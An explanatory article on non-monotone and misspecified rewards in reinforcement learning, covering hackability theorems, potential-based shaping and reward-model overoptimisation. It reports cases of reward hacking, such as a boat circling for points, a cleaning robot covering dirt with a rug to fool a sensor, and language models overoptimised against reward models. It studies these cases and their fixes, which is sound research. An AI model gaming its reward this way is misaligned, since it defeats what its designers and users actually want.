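# Non-monotone reward functions: how learned agents respond to them and exploit them

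## What it means for a reward to be non-monotone

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward that scores what it does. A reward is non-monotone in an outcome when a better outcome can earn less. Some designers choose this shape on purpose, because they want a middle value or have a reason to reward the top result less. Others create it by mistake, and the program then finds behaviour that raises the reward while worsening the result the designer cared about. Economists study the same shapes in pay schemes for people.

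### The basic terms

The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, such as a program that steers a simulated car, a language model that writes an answer or a worker on a bonus scheme. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts and receives a reward. The *return* is the sum of those rewards over an episode, such as one drive or one game. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay.

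A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It may be random; for example, in a given state the agent might turn left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. Because both the policy and the environment can be random, one policy can produce many different returns. Learning algorithms therefore compare policies by their average return, called the expected return and usually written J(π) for a policy π.

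The *designer's outcome* is the result the designer cares about, whether or not the reward measures it. The *proxy reward* is the reward used in training. A *specification error* is a difference between the reward as written and the reward the designer meant. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that changing the metric typically changes the ranking of policies, so even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises.

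A reward is *monotone* in an outcome if it never falls when that outcome improves. The same reward can be monotone in one outcome and non-monotone in another, so one has to name the outcome.

### Targets, contracts and mistakes

A heating controller might have a reward equal to minus the distance from 20 degrees, so that the reward is −3 at 17 degrees, 0 at 20 and −4 at 24. This reward is *peaked*, meaning that it is highest at an intermediate value of a measured quantity and lower on both sides. The peak is not an error, because the designer wants the room at 20 degrees. The reward is non-monotone only in the thermometer reading. It is monotone in the outcome the designer wants, since a temperature closer to 20 always gives a higher reward. When the measured quantity is internal to the agent, such as a simulated energy store, researchers call the reward *homeostatic*.

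A *contract* sets in advance what a principal, such as an employer or investor, pays an agent for each observable outcome. A shop owner may value ten sales more than six and still pay the largest bonus for six, if steady work tends to produce six sales and ten mostly come from a lucky week. The owner is then knowingly paying less for an outcome they value more.

A reward function can also rank a worse result above a better one by mistake. The best-known example is probably the boat in a racing game that circled to collect points and never finished the course. Knox and colleagues provide a more systematic example. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied 10 closely, mostly in correspondence with the researchers who wrote them. They compared a drive in which the car travels successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in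 which it stays parked. They could calculate this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

As an invented example, suppose a reward gives 1 point per 100 metres of progress and deducts 10 for a collision. On a 5-kilometre trip, a car that crashes at the halfway point scores 25 − 10 = 15, while a car that stays parked scores 0. The designer surely did not mean to rank the crash higher, but each term looks sensible alone and the error appears only when they are added together.

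Such errors also arise when designers reward behaviour that usually accompanies good driving instead of the results of good driving. Knox and colleagues found this in 13 of the 19 publications. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. The figures come from papers on research prototypes, published by 2021, and don't measure the cars on the road.

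*Reward hacking* is the usual name for gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the designer's outcome. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function. *Reward tampering*, or wireheading, is a narrower term for when the agent changes the reward function or its input, instead of the state the reward was meant to measure. For example, a heating controller would be tampering if it warmed its own thermometer instead of the room.

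### A reward that always rises can still reverse two policies

Checking that the better of any two outcomes always earns more reward is not enough to avoid mistakes, because an agent chooses among policies, and a policy can lead to several outcomes.

Suppose the reward is the square root of the outcome, so every improvement raises it. One policy always delivers an outcome of 4 and earns √4 = 2. Another delivers 0 or 10 with equal chance, so its mean outcome is 5, but its expected reward is ½·√0 + ½·√10, or about 1.58. A designer who cares about the mean outcome should prefer the second policy, but training on this reward favours the first. This is a *rank reversal*, a pair of policies where one earns more expected proxy reward and the other has the better expected outcome.

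The square root flattens as it rises. Going from 4 up to 10 adds only 1.16 to the reward, while going from 4 down to 0 costs 2, so the upside of the gamble counts for too little. Any sure outcome above 2.5 earns more than the gamble does on average, even though the gamble's mean outcome is 5. If the reward is the square of the outcome, the upside counts for too much. The gamble then earns 50 on average, while a sure 6 earns only 36 despite being better than the gamble's mean. Either curve is a mistake only if it differs from the one the designer has in mind. A designer who dislikes risk may intend the square root, in which case there is no reversal.

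The driving rewards have this defect too. Change the invented collision penalty from 10 to 40. The crash now earns −15, the parked car 0 and a completed trip 50, which is the right order. But a policy that completes a quarter of its trips and crashes on the rest earns 0.25 × 50 − 0.75 × 15 = 1.25 on average, and so outranks staying parked. Knox and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the nine published rewards. They solved for the success rate p at which driving and parking come out equal:

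G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Here G is the return of a single drive. Knox and colleagues then converted p into kilometres per collision. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where this standard does not apply. One argument for a light collision penalty is that under a heavy one, an unskilled learner may find that it does best by never moving, and never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a light penalty and raise it to its proper weight as the driving improves.

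How much can one change a reward without disturbing the order of policies? Not much. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates the exact condition, which allows three operations, alone or combined:

- multiplying the reward by a positive constant;
- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at every step for some function Φ of the state, so that the additions cancel along the way;
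- redistributing reward among the possible next states of an action while its expected reward stays the same.

Taking a square root is in general none of these.

Adding rewards up over time can reverse the order of two outcomes, just as averaging over chance can. Early deep-learning agents for Atari games trained on clipped rewards. The program cut every reward above 1 down to 1 so that one set of learning parameters would work across games. Clipping never puts a smaller reward above a larger one, but *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that when all non-zero rewards exceed 1, the agent ends up maximising how often it scores instead of how much. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, and clipping makes the two rewards identical. Two pellets then earn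 2 and one ghost earns 1, although the ghost is worth at least twice as many points as the two pellets. Agents did worse at some games when researchers removed the clipping, so a distorted reward is not always worse to learn from.

### When are two rewards "hackable"?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea of a rank reversal into a formal definition. Fix an environment and a set of policies. Two reward functions, with expected returns J₁ and J₂, are *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

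J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy return and J₂ is the true return, which reflects the outcome the designer wants, then moving from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. The rewards are *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists. The definition is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which reward is the proxy and which is the true one.

The paper's running example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but not the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms earns more than another while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be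 hackable or unhackable, depending on the values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) more than cleaning the kitchen alone.

All this holds as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can choose at random, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen is no longer safe. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, and another cleans the attic nine times in ten and always cleans the kitchen. Their proxy returns are 1 and 0.9, but their true returns are 1 and 1.9. The proxy ranks the first robot higher because it counts the small loss in the attic but not the large gain in the kitchen.

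A designer who simplifies a peaked reward runs into the same problem. Skalse and colleagues draw a true reward shaped like a bell curve over a line of positions, and a proxy that is a step function, high on part of the line and low elsewhere. In the heated room, suppose true comfort is 1 at exactly 20 degrees, 0.4 at the edge of an accepted band and 0.2 just outside it, while the proxy reward is 1 inside the band and 0 outside. A policy that stays at the edge gets a proxy reward of 1 but a comfort of only 0.4. A policy that lands on 20 degrees half the time and just outside the band the other half gets a lower average proxy reward, 0.5, but a higher average comfort, 0.6.

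The general theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. If the agent may use any stochastic policy, every pair of reward functions is hackable, with two exceptions. A pair is unhackable if both rewards put all policies in the same order (*equivalent* rewards), or if one reward is *trivial*, meaning that every policy earns the same expected return under it, as with a constant reward. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant reward, which leaves out cases such as a proxy that doubles every reward and is unhackable without being constant.

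The proof turns policies into points. For each state s and action a, let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes a in s, with later visits discounted. These are the policy's *visit counts*, and the expected return is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

that is, each reward times how often the agent collects it, added up over all states and actions. So the return is linear in the visit counts. It is not linear in the action probabilities: tossing one coin and then walking all the way left or right along a corridor is very different from tossing a coin at every step. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting shape. The points of all policies together fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies, which involve no chance.

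A policy that gives every action positive probability has its point inside the solid, so a small move in any direction within the solid leads to the point of another policy. The points with the same proxy return as this policy lie on a flat sheet through its point, and those with the same true return lie on another. If the two sheets cross, they divide the neighbourhood into four wedges, and in one of these the proxy return is higher and the true return lower than at the starting point. Any policy in that wedge forms a rank reversal with the starting policy. If the sheets coincide and the two returns rise on opposite sides, a move to either side gives a reversal. If they rise on the same side, the two returns rank all policies in the solid the same way because both are linear, and the rewards are equivalent.

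The argument needs only a small region of policies in which the agent can vary its behaviour in every direction. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when restricted to policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, or to nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain such a region.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem in a different way. It compares the directions in which each return increases fastest as the policy changes, so the proof does not require the return to be linear in the component that is wrong. The result therefore also covers agents that plan with a faulty model of their environment. Outside the same two exceptions, combining a correct reward with wrong predictions of what actions do will also reverse the ranking of some pair of policies.

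With a finite list of policies, however, the points have gaps between them, so the dangerous wedge may be empty, as it was for the robot that could not act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite list always has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. One can find such a proxy by gradually turning the true reward towards its negative. Two policies must tie before their order can flip. The reward at the first tie is therefore unhackable, since it has lost a distinction between policies without reversing any.

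*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to this second theorem by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line, as they do whenever the list has just two policies with different counts. A proxy can only rank two policies the same way as the true reward, reverse them, or tie them, and a tie makes the proxy trivial. The added condition excludes few cases in practice. A more serious limit is that the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, not that the one a designer has written is safe. In the cleaning example, raising the value of one room from 2 to 3 was enough to make the proxy unsafe.

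### A reversal exists, but will a learner find it?

A reversal between any two policies in the set satisfies the definition, regardless of where training begins, which policies it passes through or where it stops. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Many reversals are harmless because no training run would reach one of the two policies. For example, an agent that learned to wash dishes and also solved climate change would have a very high true return and an ordinary proxy return. That is enough for a reversal, but missing this policy when training on dishes is not a concern. The researchers worry more about simple behaviour with a high true return and a low proxy return, which can appear early in training, lead the designer to think the proxy works, and then disappear as the proxy return rises.

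The randomising robot example shows how little a reversal can matter. The robot's proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom. A learner that maximises this proxy cleans both rooms every time and gets a true return of at least 2, which is more than either policy in the reversed pair achieves.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy first raises the true return and then lowers it. They generated small artificial environments (grids, trees and random networks of states), drew a true reward at random, and built a series of proxies by blending it with a second random reward. For each proxy they increased the optimisation pressure in steps and tracked the true return. The theorem implies that nearly all such pairs are hackable, since random rewards are hardly ever equivalent, but the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which produced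 30,400 data points. This fall indicates *over-optimisation*, which means training or selecting on a proxy beyond the point at which the designer's outcome starts to drop.

About four in five runs escaped despite the theorem. The exact share is not very informative, because it depends on how the researchers drew the rewards, and real designers do not draw theirs at random. Hand-built proxies designed to be plausible but wrong may do worse. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which five of nine settings led to hacking.

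A rank reversal also doesn't show how large the loss is. It may be as small as a hundredth of a point or as serious as a wrecked car. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable doesn't tell us whether the trained policy is good, bad or disastrous. Skalse and colleagues themselves suggest counting only reversals in which the true returns differ by more than some margin.

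Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, go further by replacing the definition. They call the demand for unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and add that a reward can fail it without being a proxy in any ordinary sense. For example, the negative of the true reward is hackable, but no designer would choose it. Their definition starts with a base policy, which is some existing way of behaving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true return lower than the base policy's. In their traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is minus the total commuting time. The two correlate under ordinary human-like driving, which is why a designer might pick speed.

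This is much closer to what a designer wants to know, since it concerns the policy that training produces. However, the result depends on the base policy. The same trained controller can count as hacking if the base policy is a good driver and as an improvement if it is a poor one.

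## Points for progress: the boat race and the bicycle

A designer often cannot reward the intended result alone, because an untrained agent almost never achieves it. An agent that steers a boat at random will not finish a race, so it learns nothing from a reward for finishing. Designers therefore usually reward signs of progress along the way. But if the agent can collect the same reward repeatedly, it may get a higher total by never finishing.

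### The boat that stayed in the lagoon

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. It gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for moving round the course, though most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what happened when researchers used this score as a reward. They had assumed that a high score would accompany finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

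The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course in the normal way.

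The reward always rose with the number of targets hit, but it was non-monotone in the outcome the researchers cared about, because a boat that finished the race earned less than one that never did. The agent's 20 per cent lead over human players is not a fair measure of scoring skill, because the humans were presumably trying to win the race.

OpenAI suggested three remedies. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could judge some of its episodes, and a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer from them that the goal of a racing game is to finish. Clark and Amodei worried that an agent trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly infer that the penalty is small everywhere.

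The track's layout contributed to the problem, along with the scoring rule. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), who collected 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour in *AI Finds A Way*, think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had had no lagoon. Rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path is a sensible way to get it to follow the path, as long as the items don't reappear.

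### The bicycle that rode in circles

In an older case with the same structure, Randløv and Alstrøm (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, first just to stay upright and then to reach a goal a kilometre away.

Learning just to balance was difficult. In Randløv's (1998) *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), the agent received the bicycle's lean at each step, how fast the lean was changing, whether that change was speeding up, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. On average, an agent fell about 500 times before it could stay up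 for 1,000 seconds.

For the second task, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The bicycle rode around its starting point in circles of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward while it approached the goal and losing none while it moved away. This happened with an early version of the reward, and Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually get the agent to the goal.

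### What a loop is worth

In a small invented version of the task, the bicycle starts 10 steps from the goal. Each step towards the goal earns 1 point, each step away earns 0, and arriving earns a further 20 and ends the episode. A direct ride therefore earns 10 + 20 = 30 points. If the bicycle instead rides in a circle of eight steps, four towards the goal and four away, each lap earns 4 points but makes no progress. After eight laps it has 32 points, more than the direct ride earns, and after 25 laps it has 100.

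The return from circling grows with every lap, while the return from arriving is fixed, so with enough time circling earns more than the direct ride, however large the prize. Raising the prize from 20 to 200 only moves the crossover from the eighth lap to the fifty-third. Arriving also ends the episode, and with it the chance to collect more points.

Discounting limits how much reward a loop can earn. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, circling forever is worth about 51 points in the example and the direct ride about 28. With γ at 0.9, circling is worth 6 and the direct ride 14. The same reward function therefore produces an agent that circles or one that rides directly to the goal, depending on the value of γ, which designers often choose for other reasons. Discounting more heavily isn't much of a cure, though, because at 0.9 a prize 100 steps away keeps less than a thirty-thousandth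 of its value, and the agent has little reason to set out.

The same thing can happen wherever an agent can repeat a rewarded event, such as picking up a key. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from a benchmark built on the war game StarCraft II, in which each unit of an army is a separate learning agent. The designers rewarded the agents for damage to enemy units, counting both health and shields. One race, the Protoss, has shields that slowly regenerate. The agents learned to leave alive Protoss units they could have destroyed, wait for their shields to recover and then damage the shields again. Penalizing the agents for each shield point an enemy recovered would have removed the gain from this cycle, since the penalty would cancel the reward for the next round of damage.

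Their collection also includes an agent that Whidden trained to play Pokémon Red, a long adventure game. To encourage exploration, he gave it a reward whenever the screen looked different enough from every screen it had stored. With this reward, the agent left its first room but then stopped in a corner of the starting town, where changing combinations of animated water, flowers and passers-by kept earning it rewards. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. The fix was easy here because the animations changed the screen less than entering a new town did.

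### Bonuses that cancel

Subtracting 1 point for each step away from the goal repairs the bicycle's reward function. A lap then earns 4 − 4 = 0, and the direct ride still earns 30. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the general rule that, without discounting, the added rewards must sum to zero around every closed loop. Similarly, a hill walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they have descended.

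With discounting, circling still earns a little reward after the repair, because the four gains in each lap come before the four losses and so count for slightly more. At γ = 0.99 a lap nets about 0.16 points, and circling forever is worth 2. That is too little to outweigh a prize of 20, but it could matter where the real reward is small or very distant.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that leaves no residue. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

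F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Researchers call any extra reward a *shaping* reward. This form is *potential-based shaping*, which we listed earlier, as potential shaping, among the changes that preserve the order of policies.

To see why it works, follow a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the shaping rewards, discounting each by one more factor of γ than the last:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

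The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third takes away. Every potential along the way disappears like this, and after T steps only the two ends are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the path never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so it cannot change this total. Shaping therefore shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged.

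We can also check this one decision at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the best return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), as derived in Brown University's slides. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, shaping doesn't change which action is best.

In the bicycle example, a shaping reward can replace the one-sided point for approaching. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, it is −10 at the start and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, riding directly to the goal, circling forever and standing still at the start all collect shaping rewards with a discounted total of 10. Standing still, for example, earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step, which adds up to 10 when discounted over an endless run. Only the direct ride also receives the prize for arriving, which is worth about 18 after discounting.

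In episodes that end, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the agent stops, so it can bias the agent towards one ending over another. The standard precaution is to give every final state a potential of 0, whether the bicycle has arrived or fallen over.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal. A bonus that is not a difference of potentials can be harmless in one environment and very harmful in another. Points for targets, for example, would work well on a course where each target appears only once.

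### What the guarantee leaves out

Under the theorem, a policy that is best under the original reward stays best after shaping, even if it is a bad policy. In CoastRunners the original reward was the game's score, so adding a potential for distance along the course would not have changed how much more reward the boat earned in the lagoon than by finishing. The researchers would have had to change the original reward itself, for instance by rewarding the boat for finishing and using the potential to guide it round the track.

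The theorem also does not guarantee that a learner will find the best policy. An agent with limited training time may learn a worse one, and the choice of potential affects how likely this is. According to Brown University's slides, a potential equal to the best return available from each state would let a standard planning method finish in a single round of calculation, but a designer who had those values would already have solved the problem. A poor potential can lead the agent to explore the wrong places early on, though it would do no harm if training time were unlimited.

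*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) combines correct shaping with a deliberately faulty reward. A simulated robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The true reward counts only deliveries to the bin. The proxy reward is faulty because it comes from a sensor that counts every cell that looks clean, including covered ones. During training the robot earns the change in the sensor's count, so it gains no extra reward from cleaning the same cell twice.

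Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and scored 24.0 on the sensor, the maximum, with no deliveries. The other carried dirt to the bin and scored nearly the same, 23.9, with 3.6 deliveries on average.

Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each action, on the sensor reward for 500 episodes of 40 steps. Shaping rewards encouraged it to move towards the nearest dirt and, whenever it was carrying some, towards the bin. The final policy scored 23 on the sensor, used the rug twice and delivered nothing. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because the sensor already reads 20 before the robot does anything. The shaping could not make delivery more rewarding than covering, because the shaping terms cancel. Covering is also quicker, since the robot can go straight on to the next dirty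 cell.

A second agent received a penalty of 2 for each use of the rug, and another penalty of 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Covering a cell now earned 1 − 2 = −1. This agent also scored 23 on the sensor, but it delivered two of the four units and never used the rug.

| Final policy | Sensor score | Deliveries | Uses of the rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
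| With penalties | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The penalties probably don't account for all of the improvement. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every batch it learned from came from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these recordings, and the agent slid back towards delivering nothing. Osei does not report results for an agent with only the penalties or only the recordings, and tested both trained agents on a single layout.

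The paper's mathematical result is an identity. Over any episode,

gain in sensor score = deliveries + cost,

where the cost is the number of rugs used, plus 1 if the robot ends the episode still carrying dirt. The reason is that each unit of dirt that leaves the sensor's view is either covered, delivered or still in the robot. It follows that if a designer could stop the robot from ever running up a cost above K, deliveries would fall short of the sensor gain by at most K. Osei did not train an agent under such a hard limit.

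The identity also shows that subtracting the cost once from the sensor gain leaves the number of deliveries, which is the true reward. The penalties therefore repair the faulty reward itself, but only because the designer knew both ways of cheating and could detect them. In a real building, a sensor that could detect dirt under rugs would have made the cheap sensor unnecessary.

Osei's figures show that the repair was incomplete. The second agent had a sensor gain of 3, two deliveries and a cost of 1. It used no rugs, so the cost must come from a unit of dirt it was still carrying at the end, although the paper describes the policy as free of such behaviour. Discounting may be part of the explanation. The robot earns its point when it picks up the dirt but is penalised only at the last step. At Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away weighs slightly less than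 1. Shaping aside, it was therefore worth picking up dirt early even if it never reached the bin.

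## Learned reward models: quality that rises, then falls

Designers wrote the rewards for the boat race, the bicycle and the cleaning robot by hand. This is hard to do for a language model, because nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply. Developers therefore often train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its score as the reward. The score is an imperfect proxy for quality. As developers optimise the language model against it, answer quality typically rises and then falls, while the score keeps going up.

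### Fitting a reward model and optimising it

The training data are comparisons. A person sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The *reward model* is usually a language model modified to produce a single number, r̂, instead of text. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(person prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r̂(y) − r̂(y′))).

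When two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as possible.

Developers commonly optimise against the score in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to the same prompt and the program returns the one with the highest score, leaving the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, developers update the language model in many small steps so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

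Both methods move the policy away from the original model. The usual measure of the distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y and π(y) is the probability under the new policy. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the new policy always gives an answer that the original gave one time in eight, the KL divergence is log 8, or about 2.1. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

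For best-of-n we can calculate the KL divergence without knowing anything about the answers, as long as no two scores tie. Rank all possible answers by score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n lands at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection makes an answer at u more likely by that factor. The KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1)·log u over the selected answers. Since log u averages −1/n there, the result is

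KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Picking the best of 10 costs 1.4 nats, the best of 1,000 costs 5.9, and the best of 60,000 costs 10.

### The experiment with a "gold" judge

Measuring how quality changes during optimisation takes a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they scaled so that the language model averaged 0 before optimisation.

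With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The values of a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a determines how fast quality rises at first, and b determines how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the very start, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

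The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

To find the turning points, set the slopes to zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. The gain is gone at d = a/b, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at

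d = e^(a/b − 1),

with a height of b times that distance. The gain is gone at e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, quality under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or n of about 147.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
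| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The first ten samples bring 83 per cent of the possible gain, and going from 147 to 1,000 lowers quality very little. Best-of-n reduces quality slowly because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew about in proportion to the steps.

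The peak is also harder to predict for reinforcement learning. If a/b is 3.3 instead of 3, the best-of-n peak moves out by 10 per cent in d, but the reinforcement-learning peak moves out by 35 per cent in d, or 82 per cent in KL.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL is a poor way to compare the two. Their gold-score curves were more similar when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

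Larger proxies had a smaller b, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak score from the proxy's size. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the proxies, but going over the same data four times instead of once did not.

Gao and colleagues also print the answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was a sponge, the right answer, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado. The proxy scored it much higher than the sponge, but the gold judge gave it −0.34. Single questions don't follow the average curve, however, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold judge scored at 0.55, above the right answer. The gold judge is itself a reward model that makes errors, and the experiment measures only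 how far the proxies depart from it, without checking its scores against human judgment.

### Why the curve bends

Random error in the scores isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. Then, measured from the averages,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is noise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. But a higher score still means higher expected quality, so this kind of noise flattens the curve but never turns it downwards.

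Quality falls only if the reward model's errors matter more as selection gets stricter. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a feature that earns it an enormous score regardless of its quality, and that the reward model scores all other answers perfectly. Such an answer is chosen whenever a batch contains one, and its quality is on average no better than the original model's. A batch of 10 contains one only 1 per cent of the time, a batch of 1,000 63 per cent of the time and a batch of 5,000 almost always. If quality follows a bell curve, the expected quality of the chosen answer, in standard deviations above the average, is 1.52 for a batch of 10, 2.27 for 100, 1.19 for 1,000 and 0.02 for 5,000.

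Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to errors like this, which appear when optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In that data longer answers might always be better, for example, so the reward model goes on favouring length well past the point where it helps. (Some developers respond with a penalty on length.)

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same effect algebraically, by splitting the reward into a true part q and a spurious part s:

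r = αq + (1 − α)s.

Suppose developers maximize the expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the original model. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/λ). This factor equals e^(αq/λ) times e^((1 − α)s/λ), so a smaller λ amplifies both parts. The paper gives an example in which training makes acceptable answers rarer, even though the reward seemed to predict them well beforehand.

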